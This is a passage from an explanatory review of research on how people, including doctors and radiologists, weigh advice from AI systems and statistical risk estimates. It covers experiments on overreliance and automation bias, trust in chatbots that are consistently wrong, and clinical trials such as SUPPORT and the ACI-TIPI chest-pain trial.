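Participants adjusted their estimates toward the AI's too much when they were nearly certain and too little when they were unsure. The overadjustment may be smaller than it looks, because people who say 2.5% are often overconfident and have good reason to revise their estimate. The underadjustment may also be smaller, because the AI judged the same photograph and some of its evidence was therefore not new to participants. But the pattern is still the reverse of what Bayes' rule predicts, since the same evidence should move a probability near 50% by more percentage points than one near 0% or 100%. Confident participants barely changed their estimates when the AI agreed with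 them.

Kovach and colleagues told half of the participants how accurate the AI was, including how often it was right about people over and under 21. Their recall of these figures was somewhat closer to the truth than the other participants' guesses, but they revised their estimates in much the same way and ended up no more accurate. Publishing a tool's accuracy is a common recommendation, but in this experiment it did not help people decide how much weight to give the tool's advice.

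### Advice that is wrong

An AI can also affect whether people answer at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and let people decline to answer. They chose questions that the AI they used would nearly always get wrong.

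In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while those who could consult the AI declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment without monetary stakes, when the AI was available, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale and the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question, they consulted the AI less and were right more often. With the AI, they declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2% without the incentives, but people without the AI declined 41% of the time under the same incentives. The effect persisted when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

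The loss of accuracy resulted from the choice of questions and does not predict how people would perform with a good tool. Participants also had no way of knowing that the AI was unreliable on this topic, and it makes sense to answer more questions when using a source that is usually right. It is more worrying that they did not seem to consider whether an AI was likely to know such obscure details. People face a similar problem when they ask a language model how likely a new kind of project is to succeed, because the model will usually give a number even if there is no good reference class to base it on.

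People might learn from experience to distrust a bad advisor. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this over five short conversations. Students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer to a question the student had felt unsure about.

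In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded 95% of students, and one that had always been wrong still persuaded 61%. About 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. The model was no more persuasive when arguing for a true answer than for a false one, and students' accuracy on the final question went from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it.

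Without feedback, people did not learn to tell the consistently right model from the consistently wrong one. They went along with the wrong model 48% of the time and the right one 38%. In another experiment with feedback, language models persuaded people 83% of the time, and human advisors did so 65% of the time.

These rates are probably near the upper end of what a model can achieve, because the questions were hard and the students weren't strongly committed to their final answers. The role of feedback is likely to generalize better. Someone who gets an 18-month forecast for a project has to wait 18 months to find out whether it was right, and by then many other things could explain the result.

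### Making people decide first

Cognitive forcing, a proposed protection against bad advice, means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can rely on it. The most common version makes them record their own answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, tested this and other versions. Cognitive forcing reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than showing them explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced that reliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

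Answering before seeing the AI's answer is clearly not enough by itself to prevent errors. After answering first, Kovach's participants still misjudged how far to revise their answers, Jones's students followed a model that had been wrong four times in a row, and the people diagnosing dengue picked up a mistaken sense of what was common from a skewed tool. People can compare their first answer with the advice, but the comparison does not show which is better. Researchers need the first answer, though, to calculate how far people moved.

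### One-way advice and conversation

A risk score normally gives one-way advice, since the user reads it and decides. A chatbot allows follow-up questions, which could help people notice its mistakes. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) compared the two kinds of advice by reanalyzing data from earlier experiments.

In the conversational data, 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, they were right 55.5% of the time. After accounting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimated that working with GPT-4o, which scored 71% alone, added 24 percentage points to people's accuracy, and working with a weaker model, which scored 39% alone, added 16. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, so they were not just copying its answers.

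The one-way data came from 1,621 people who saw an AI's answer with an explanation but could not reply. The advice helped them when the AI was right, but on every question the AI got wrong, people who had seen its advice did worse than people working alone. Overall, they achieved only 21–38% of the improvement available to someone who always knew whether to follow the AI.

The two sets of data came from different people, questions and AI systems, so conversation may not fully explain the difference. Still, the one-way result shows that people who can't tell good advice from bad will gain when a tool is right and lose when it is wrong, so the net benefit depends on the tool's error rate.

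Information can also get lost in conversation. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

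When given the full scenarios, the language models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. People without a language model chose the right action about as often as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

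In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models' responses included a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, and many participants then left it out of their final answer. The models produced an average of 2.2 suggested conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3, and their lists were only slightly more accurate than the full set of suggestions, so participants were not very good at picking out the correct ones. In an extreme case, two people who described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words received different advice. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

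The models in this trial, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now well behind the best available, and a newer one might ask better questions. But any advisor depends on what the user reports. If a patient doesn't mention that her headache came on suddenly, she is in effect asking about a different and much less dangerous reference class. A risk calculator with a fixed list of questions avoids this problem, but it misses anything not on the list.

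### Students, online panels and artificial tasks

Many of the participants in these experiments were students or members of online panels who earned a small fee. They had no patient or project of their own and little to lose from a mistake. In the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did, perhaps because of their effort, their skill or the tasks that researchers gave them. An average from an online panel may therefore not carry over to surgeons or budget officials. Experience does not always make people better at taking advice, as Logg's professional forecasters showed.

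The tasks leave out most of what might justify overriding a tool. In the face experiment, the person and the AI looked at the same photograph, so the person could have no private information like the professor's broken leg. A doctor who examines a patient often has information that a tool lacks. These experiments are therefore poor evidence of how often experienced people are right to disagree with a formula.

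Researchers also decide how often the advice is wrong. The tools in the dengue experiment were wrong half the time, and the film AI was almost always wrong. These experiments show how people react to errors, but not how much harm those reactions would cause if the tool were wrong in one case in twenty. Most experiments also last less than an hour, so they can't show whether people adapt or lose skill over months of use.

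### People with AI, compared with either alone

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments, mostly on choices from a fixed set of options. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

Whether the combination beat both depended heavily on which was better to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone outperformed people, the pair did 0.54 worse than the AI. One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks and shows the contrast well:

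| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. On the bird images, participants could apparently recognize many of the AI's mistakes. On the hotel reviews, participants working alone barely did better than chance, and they lost accuracy by overruling an AI that was usually better than they were.

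Statistical aids mostly resemble the hotel-review case, because formulas usually match or outperform experts. Giving someone a good formula will therefore probably lead to better decisions than before, but worse ones than using the formula alone. This does not mean the person should be removed from the decision. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems, and many institutions require this for legal or ethical reasons.

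The size of the shortfall is uncertain. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. The shortfall appeared again in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, but only 171 of its 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. That analysis also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based decision aids, so it covers chatbots much better than risk scores.

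In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) responds to the 2024 analysis by urging researchers to study how people learn to work with an AI. Jones's results support this, since people began to distinguish good assistants from bad ones only when they found out who had been right.

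Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing the work so that the person and the AI each do the part they do better. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone, 0.22, was not statistically significant. In 2026, experiments with some division of labor showed better results on both comparisons, although other differences between the experiments could explain this. With a medical risk score, for example, the doctor could leave the probability to the formula, check for facts the formula lacks, and decide with the patient what risk justifies treatment.

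## Trials that gave doctors statistical risk estimates

To test whether statistical risk estimates change doctors' decisions, some researchers describe invented patients in writing, with or without an estimate, and ask doctors what they would do. Others give doctors estimates for real patients and record the care those patients receive. Estimates usually change some decisions about invented patients, but the changes tend to be smaller in real care, where several trials found none.

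### Decisions about patients on paper

After a blood clot in a leg vein or a lung, patients take a blood thinner for at least three months. The doctor then decides whether to stop, which raises the risk of another clot, or to continue indefinitely, which raises the risk of bleeding. VTE-PREDICT is an online calculator that estimates both risks from 14 patient characteristics. *Impact of the VTE-PREDICT calculator on clinicians' decision making in fictional patients* (Duijzer, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) tested it with six written cases on 93 clinicians, most of them specialists at academic hospitals.

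One group of clinicians proposed a treatment for each patient without the calculator, then saw the calculated risks and answered again. They changed 35% of their proposals. The share ranged from 5% for a patient whose clot had a clear cause to 67% for an 85-year-old woman with a 22% risk of bleeding within five years if she stayed on treatment. Most of the changes in her case were toward shorter treatment.

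The other group saw the risks from the start, and its proposals were much like the first group's initial ones. It chose to stop treatment or set an end date in 41% of cases, compared with 36% for clinicians who hadn't seen the risks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups' results were similar partly because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In one case, 42% of the clinicians changed their proposal, but they showed no clear preference for longer or shorter treatment.

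Answering twice also seems to have affected what clinicians proposed. For the 85-year-old, clinicians who first answered without the risk estimates made significantly different final proposals from those who saw the same estimates immediately. Duijzer and colleagues suggest that the first group had guessed lower than 22%, were surprised by the estimate, and overcompensated. A before-and-after comparison can therefore exaggerate how much an estimate affects decisions.

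These changes cannot be called improvements, because the researchers deliberately chose patients for whom it is unclear whether to stop or continue, so no answer counted as right. The calculator also did not increase agreement among clinicians. The most popular answer to each case drew 67% of the responses from those who saw the risks and 76% from those who did not, though this difference could also be due to chance. The calculator gives two risks but no guidance on how to weigh a bleed against a clot, and 24% of the clinicians who used it said the numbers were hard to apply in practice.

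An experiment on statins, which lower cholesterol, has two conflicting standards for judging the doctors' decisions. Sekaran, Sussman and colleagues (2013), in *Providing clinicians with a patient's 10-year cardiovascular risk improves their statin prescribing*, mailed five cases to 1,500 American primary care doctors and analyzed 498 replies. Every doctor received the facts needed to calculate each patient's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. About half also received the calculated risk.

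On average, the doctors without statistical risk estimates put the risk at about 19% for a 70-year-old man whose calculated risk was 22%, and at about 20% for a 55-year-old woman whose calculated risk was only 7%. They may have relied too heavily on LDL cholesterol, the "bad" kind, which was slightly higher in the woman.

The table shows how many doctors in each group would prescribe a statin. It also gives the recommendations of the US guideline in force at the time and of a newer approach, under which doctors treat the patients who stand to benefit most.

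| Patient and ten-year risk | Without the risk score | With the risk score | US guideline | Benefit-based approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 52, risk 2% | 76% | 67% | Optional | No statin |
| Man, 70, risk 22% | 41% | 73% | Optional | Statin |
| Woman, 55, risk 7% | 74% | 65% | No statin | Statin |
| Man, 52, risk 13% | 20% | 26% | No statin | Statin |
| Man, 71, risk 21% | 12% | 27% | No statin | Statin |

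The score improved decisions about three patients and worsened them for the 55-year-old woman when judged by the newer, benefit-based approach, which Sekaran and colleagues favor. The small change for the 52-year-old man could be chance. The score improved decisions about the 55-year-old woman and worsened them for the 71-year-old man when judged by the guideline. The word "improves" in the paper's title therefore depends on accepting the benefit-based approach. Doctors did at least respond sensibly to risk, prescribing more for high-risk patients and less for low-risk ones. But two-thirds would still have given a statin to a woman whose risk they knew was 2%.

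*Surgical decision making in the setting of severe traumatic brain injury* (Williamson, Ryser and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 139 neurosurgeons at a conference about two patients with severe head injuries and bleeding that pressed on the brain. The surgeons could recommend surgery, medical treatment without surgery, or comfort care, which means withholding or withdrawing life support. Half of them also saw estimates from a calculator called CRASH, which gave each patient a 93% chance of being dead, in a vegetative state or severely disabled after six months.

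For the first patient, who was 77, the share of surgeons advising against an operation rose from 13% without the calculator to 30% with it. For the second, who was 60, it rose from 37% to 45%, which could be chance. The surgeons' median estimate of the 77-year-old's chance of being able to communicate and manage daily activities after six months fell from 30% to 20%, still well above what the calculator implied.

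This is also hard to call an improvement. CRASH predicts how patients like these fare, but not how much an operation would help them. Even with a 93% chance of a bad outcome, the decision to operate might depend on whether the patient would accept living with severe disability. Such forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If doctors withdraw treatment because the outlook is poor and the patient dies as a result, the death looks like a correct prediction in the records.

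### SUPPORT

In the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments (SUPPORT), researchers tried to change the care of real patients near the end of life. Connors, Dawson and colleagues published the results in 1995 as *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*. The patients were adults at five American teaching hospitals who had at least one of nine life-threatening diagnoses, and almost half of them died within six months.

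For the first two years, the researchers observed 4,301 patients without intervening. When a patient preferred not to have cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), only 47% of doctors knew it. Of the do-not-resuscitate orders, 46% were written within two days of death. Among patients who died, 38% had spent at least ten days in intensive care. Families reported that half of the conscious patients who died in the hospital had moderate to severe pain at least half the time.

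The researchers then ran a two-year controlled trial with another 4,804 patients, randomizing doctors by specialty group. The doctors of 2,652 patients received estimates of each patient's chance of surviving to every day up to six months, along with the likely outcome of CPR and the likely level of disability after two months. A specially trained nurse also met repeatedly with the patient, family and staff to find out what the patient wanted, explain the likely outcomes, encourage pain control and help everyone plan ahead. The other 2,152 patients formed the control group.

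The intervention did not improve care. In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed their CPR preferences, compared with 37% in the control group. The results for the trial's five targets appear below as adjusted ratios, where 1 means no difference between the groups.

| Target | Ratio, intervention to control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and timing of do-not-resuscitate orders | 1.02 | 0.90 to 1.15 |
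| Doctors' knowledge that a patient did not want CPR | 1.22 | 0.99 to 1.49 |
| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 | 0.87 to 1.07 |
| Reported pain | 1.15 | 1.00 to 1.33 |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 | 0.99 to 1.12 |

The confidence intervals are consistent with some improvement in doctors' knowledge of their patients' wishes, but with at most a very small reduction in time spent in intensive care. Pain was, if anything, slightly worse in the intervention group. The trial provides evidence about decisions and outcomes, but none of its five targets measured whether doctors' survival estimates became more accurate.

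The intervention combined estimates with nursing support, and the trial can't separate their effects. This would have been a serious problem if care had improved, because the nurse might have caused all of the improvement. Since care did not improve even with the nurse's help, the estimates alone would probably have failed too.

### Why SUPPORT failed

Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, sorted critics' explanations for the intervention's failure into eleven groups. Many critics blamed its delivery, saying that doctors could too easily ignore the nurses, that the approach was too polite, that the researchers presented the information badly, or that they left out primary care doctors and reached patients too late. Others thought that the selection of patients had biased the trial against finding an effect, or that the trial measured the wrong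 outcomes. Some denied that usual care had serious flaws.

Lynn and colleagues examined ten of the eleven explanations and judged that none was adequate to explain the failure. They left the last one, that SUPPORT was wrong to try to improve dying patients' care through better individual decisions at all, to a companion paper. But judging the explanations one at a time is a weak test, because several modest flaws could together have caused the trial to fail. Lynn and some of her coauthors had also worked on SUPPORT, so they were not neutral judges.

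Delivery is the explanation with the most data. In *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*, Murphy, Kreling and colleagues (2000) found that the medical team received the survival estimates on time, on the third day, in 83% of cases. Nurses averaged 8.5 contacts with each patient and 7.6 with family members or others speaking for the patient, but only 3.5 with doctors. Murphy and colleagues concluded that the staff had carried out the intervention vigorously and completely.

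That seems fair for the survival estimates, but less so for the patients' wishes. In the first week, patients' own statements of what they wanted were unavailable in 56% of cases, and only 39% of the interview reports for the remaining patients arrived on time. So most doctors had the outside view by the third day, but many still lacked information about what the patient wanted. The nurses doubted that the trial would meet its targets.

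Another possibility is that the estimates gave doctors little new information. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) compared the formula behind the estimates with doctors' own predictions. Given one patient who survived six months and one who did not, the formula assigned the survivor the better chance about 78% of the time, and doctors did equally well. Combining the formula with the doctor's estimate raised the figure to 82%, so the formula added a little information.

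According to a commentary published by CancerNetwork, the doctors in SUPPORT were quite accurate on average, but patients with cancer generally overestimated how long they would live. Patients who acknowledged even a 10% chance of dying within six months were much more likely to prefer comfort care. This suggests that the survival estimates might have changed more decisions if they had reliably reached the patients.

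### Two trials with chest pain

Emergency doctors have to decide quickly whether to send a patient with chest pain home, to an ordinary ward or to a coronary care unit, which monitors heart patients intensively. Most patients with chest pain are not having a heart attack, so better risk estimates could prevent many needless admissions.

Lee, Pearson and Johnson (1995) tested risk estimates in a trial with 1,921 patients at an urban teaching hospital. They alternated five-week periods with and without the intervention, separated by two-week breaks, for six cycles. During the intervention periods, doctors received a risk estimate and a triage recommendation on flowsheets and stickers when they first evaluated a patient, and again before each morning's rounds if the patient stayed.

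The information had no detectable effect. Doctors admitted 52% of patients during the intervention periods and 51% during the others. In both, they sent 10% to coronary care, stays averaged 4.9 days, and costs were similar. Even low-risk patients, for whom an estimate should have been most useful, received the same care. Lee and colleagues concluded that information was not enough without direct human contact, although SUPPORT had provided considerable contact and did no better.

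A larger trial, *Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (1998), had more success. It covered 10,689 patients in ten emergency departments. The tool calculates the probability that a patient's heart muscle is not getting enough blood. In the trial, a computer either printed this probability on the patient's electrocardiogram, which the doctor would read anyway, or left it off.

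The gains were clearest when trainee doctors evaluated patients without supervision. With the probability on the tracing, these doctors sent 56% of patients home instead of 45%, and 10% to coronary care instead of 14%. At hospitals with large coronary care units, doctors also sent half as many patients with stable angina, a less dangerous kind of chest pain, to those units. Doctors appropriately admitted 96% of patients who had a heart attack or unstable angina, with or without the probability.

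The researchers checked these decisions against each patient's eventual diagnosis and found that they were better. Doctors admitted fewer people who didn't need it without sending home more of those who did. But the gains came in particular groups of hospitals and doctors, and some could have been due to chance. For example, in hospitals with large coronary care units, the share of patients without a heart problem who were admitted to those units fell from 15% to 12%, but the evidence for that change was weak.

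*What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, a study of a similar tool, reports that trainee doctors' use of coronary care fell sharply after a departmental conference described the tool, at least six months before its trial began. The doctors became as accurate as the tool at its best, whether or not they ever used it. Something else at the hospital may have caused the change. But if doctors can learn from a tool which symptoms matter and keep applying the lesson, a trial like Lee's, in which doctors at the same hospital worked with and without the estimates, would underestimate the tool's value.

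### Scores for heart disease

The largest group of trials concerns cardiovascular risk scores, which estimate a healthy person's chance of a first heart attack or stroke. *Impact of provision of cardiovascular disease risk estimates to healthcare professionals* (Usher-Smith, Silarova and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 17 studies that tested the effect of the estimate alone, without coaching or exercise programs.

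The reviewed studies of perceived risk all tested patients, not doctors. In one, the share of people who perceived their own risk accurately rose from 34% to 74% immediately after they learned their score. This improvement may not last. In a randomized trial, people who received a score perceived about the same risk four weeks later as people who did not. In another study, about one in ten people changed their perceived risk in the opposite direction from the feedback.

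Doctors prescribed more when they had risk scores, mainly for patients at high risk. In a Scottish trial, researchers put a risk score on the front of the charts of alternate patients at a diabetes clinic. The scores made no clear difference overall. But among patients with a five-year risk above 20%, doctors changed blood-pressure treatment for 23% of those with a score and 10% of those without, and changed cholesterol drugs for 20% and 9%. These results come from only 323 patients and six doctors.

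Other trials were less encouraging. Sheridan and Crespo (2008), in *Does the routine use of global coronary heart disease risk scores translate*, describe a trial with 164 trainee doctors and 368 patients, in which adding risk scores to patients' charts made no detectable difference to statin prescribing. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. In another trial, across 27 practices, doctors with a paper risk chart had twice the odds of prescribing heart drugs, and their patients ended up with lower blood pressure. Doctors with both the paper chart and a computer system that calculated the risk prescribed no more than those with neither. It is hard to see why adding the computer would cancel the chart's effect, so one of the two results may be due to chance.

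Cochrane's *Clinical effects of cardiovascular risk scores in people without cardiovascular disease* (2017) pooled 41 trials with 194,035 participants. Among higher-risk people, 15.7% of those whose scores were provided started or increased a cholesterol drug, compared with 10.7% of those given usual care. Prescribing of blood-pressure drugs rose similarly, and average blood pressure fell by about 3 points. But the share of people who developed heart disease or had a stroke was nearly the same, at 5.4% in the score groups and 5.3% in the usual-care groups. Only three trials, with about 99,000 participants, measured this outcome, and Cochrane rates all of this evidence as low quality.

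The extra prescriptions could still have been worthwhile. Suppose 100 people each have a 20% chance of a heart attack or stroke over ten years, and a statin would cut that to 15%. If the scores lead doctors to treat five more of them, that would prevent 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 heart attacks or strokes in ten years, or one for every 400 people scored. The pooled result is compatible with a benefit of about this size, since its confidence interval runs from 5% fewer events to 8% more. A risk estimate can improve decisions and still affect health too little for even a very large trial to detect, because it changes the treatment of so few people.

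### Predictions that prompt a conversation

More recent trials have used machine learning to pick out patients whose doctors should act. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* reports a trial of 20,506 cancer patients. A model predicted which patients were at high risk of dying, and their clinicians received prompts to talk with them about their illness and priorities. The share of encounters with high-risk patients that included such a conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. Chemotherapy and similar treatment at the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%.

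This is close to what SUPPORT was intended to achieve. Here too the researchers tested a combined intervention, so the prompts may have mattered more than the predictions. Clinicians still recorded no conversation in the great majority of encounters with high-risk patients.

A 2024 trial with 4,450 patients, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, tested what further prompts could add. According to a summary in *Proceedings of the 16th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2024), even the control group's clinicians received messages naming their high-risk patients. Some clinicians also saw how often they held these conversations compared with their peers, and some patients filled in a short questionnaire before appointments to prepare them. Combining the peer comparisons and the questionnaire brought a marginal improvement over the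 messages alone. Because every clinician had the predictions, the trial could not measure their effect.

### Why estimates often leave care unchanged

Doctors' existing knowledge explains part of the pattern. The doctors in SUPPORT already predicted survival about as well as the formula did, and the formula's estimates had little effect. The doctors in the statin experiment misjudged risk badly, and the score changed their prescribing a lot. The trainees in the chest pain trial, who probably had the most to learn, also responded strongly to the probability on the tracing.

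Treatment thresholds also matter. Guidelines recommend heart drugs above a certain level of risk, so a score above that level gives the doctor a clear reason to prescribe. This fits the Scottish result, where the effect was concentrated in patients whose risk was above 20%. Doctors have no comparable threshold for discussing resuscitation, so a doctor who lowers her estimate of a patient's chance of survival from 50% to 40% may reasonably see no need to act differently.

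Attaching a recommended action to a risk estimate seems neither necessary nor sufficient to change doctors' decisions. The doctors in Lee's study ignored the triage recommendations they received, while the probability printed on the electrocardiogram changed decisions without a recommendation. Presentation can still make a difference. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes two studies of one model that predicts nausea after surgery. The first used a tool meant to assist anesthesiologists' judgment, and the second used a more directive tool. The results were very different, although the studies also differed in design.

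Timing is harder to judge. The electrocardiogram showed the doctor the probability at the moment of decision, but Lee's estimates also arrived during the emergency evaluation. SUPPORT's usually arrived by the third day, early enough to be useful, but they may have had little effect because nothing forced doctors to decide on any particular day. A doctor can put off a conversation about resuscitation until the patient is close to death, and observations from SUPPORT's first two years show that many did.

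Doctors responding to a written case don't have this option. They see an estimate and must decide immediately, with no family to consult, no colleagues to persuade and no other patients waiting. Their stated decisions are therefore a reasonable test of whether they understand an estimate and consider it relevant, but probably overstate how much it will change care. The size of the overstatement is unknown, because these experiments and trials involved different doctors, diseases and decisions. Measuring it directly would require giving the same doctors the same estimates for similar patients, first on paper and then on the ward.

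## Experiments that gave doctors AI diagnoses

The risk calculators in those trials used a few recorded facts, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Newer AI tools analyze the X-ray itself or the full case notes, and give a probability of disease or a named diagnosis. Many of these tools, working alone, match or outperform doctors. But they often use the same evidence as the doctor, which makes it harder for her to work out what their advice adds. In some experiments doctors gave AI diagnoses too little weight, and in others they made errors by following incorrect ones.

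### Chest X-rays and 227 radiologists

The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is the most informative of these studies, because it measured what doctors believed with and without the AI. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely, so the task resembled their ordinary job. For each patient, they estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

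Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The experimenters varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can answer questions that the X-ray alone cannot. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays but had no access to histories, and the radiologists knew this.

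Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital. By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the participants. A decision maker who combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's in the best possible way would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although it narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. Seeing the clinical history did help, reducing the average distance between their probabilities and the panel's verdict by 4%.

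The AI's effect depended on the probability it gave. When it gave a condition a probability below 20%, radiologists who saw the prediction became more accurate. When it gave a probability between about 20% and 60%, they became less accurate and made more wrong decisions. Too few cases had predictions above 80% to measure the effect in that range. The AI also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who would otherwise have been confident that a condition was absent.

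Since extra information does not make an ideal Bayesian less accurate on average, the radiologists must have been combining the evidence wrongly.

### Too little weight and too much double-counting

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights in their log-odds model from the cases that the same radiologist read both with and without the AI. The radiologists showed automation neglect, giving the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where an ideal Bayesian would give each a weight of 1. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. The model that included both mistakes fitted the data much better than models in which the radiologists allowed for the overlap.

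With these weights, the doctor in the pneumonia example would move from 20% to about 30%. This is close to the 27% that was right when she and the AI had responded to the same shadow, because giving the AI's prediction too little weight nearly cancels the effect of counting the shadow twice.

It does not cancel in the large-shadow case, where the doctor started at 80% and the AI's 31% should have lowered her estimate. With the estimated weights, she would instead raise it to about 83%. Giving the AI little weight makes this increase smaller but can't turn it into a decrease.

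Agarwal and colleagues grouped the real assessments by how ignoring the overlap should affect them. The table shows how the radiologists' average error changed when they saw the AI's output. Error is the gap, in percentage points, between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict of 0% or 100%.

| Predicted effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in average error with AI |
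|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25% | 9.5 points smaller |
| Moves the right way, but perhaps too far | 52% | 3.2 points larger |
| Moves the wrong way | 23% | 4.2 points larger |

Weighted by their share of assessments, these changes add up to almost exactly zero, which is the experiment's average result. The AI gave a large benefit in a quarter of the assessments, but small losses across the rest cancelled it out. Training radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them to allow for the overlap, would move them further in the wrong direction in nearly a quarter of cases.

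### The panel as the standard of truth

One objection to the experiment is that it judged answers by whether they agreed with a panel of five experts, who could be wrong. If the panel missed a tumor that the AI found, the AI and any radiologist who followed it would be marked wrong. This problem could be worst in ambiguous cases, which are also where the AI appeared to do harm.

Agarwal and colleagues reply that most chest conditions have no definitive test. Where one exists, doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect are ill, so the results would come from a biased sample. The US Food and Drug Administration often accepts similar panels when it evaluates medical AI. The pattern also held when the researchers used the other participants' opinions instead of the panel's, kept the panel's average probability instead of converting it to a yes or no, lowered the threshold for a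 yes from 50% to 30%, or dropped cases where the panel did not clearly favor one answer.

The last of these checks largely resolves the concern about ambiguous cases. But all the alternatives rest on radiologists' opinions, so none can detect mistakes that radiologists in general make. The panel had also read the clinical histories, which gave an advantage to participants who saw them too and may account for some of the benefit of the history. This also made the test harder for the AI, which still outperformed most participants.

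The radiologists' decisions did not affect real patients, but this probably matters less. The radiologists were about as accurate as the doctors who originally read the same X-rays, and paying some of the radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

### When the AI is wrong

Other researchers have planted wrong suggestions to see whether doctors follow them. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists use the standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. The researchers wrote a suggested rating for each scan, presented it as an AI's, and made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong.

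The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) counts the study among the main evidence of harm from AI but classes such simulated reading experiments as preliminary.

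Both figures for each group come from readings with suggestions, so the difference between them combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the least experienced group would be right about 62% of the time overall. If 5% were wrong and these radiologists reacted to the tool the same way, they would be right about 77% of the time.

In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors read the same scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels of the brain. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it did not change.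 Each group made only 30 of these readings, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the harm clearly came from the AI's mistakes.

Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial run in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

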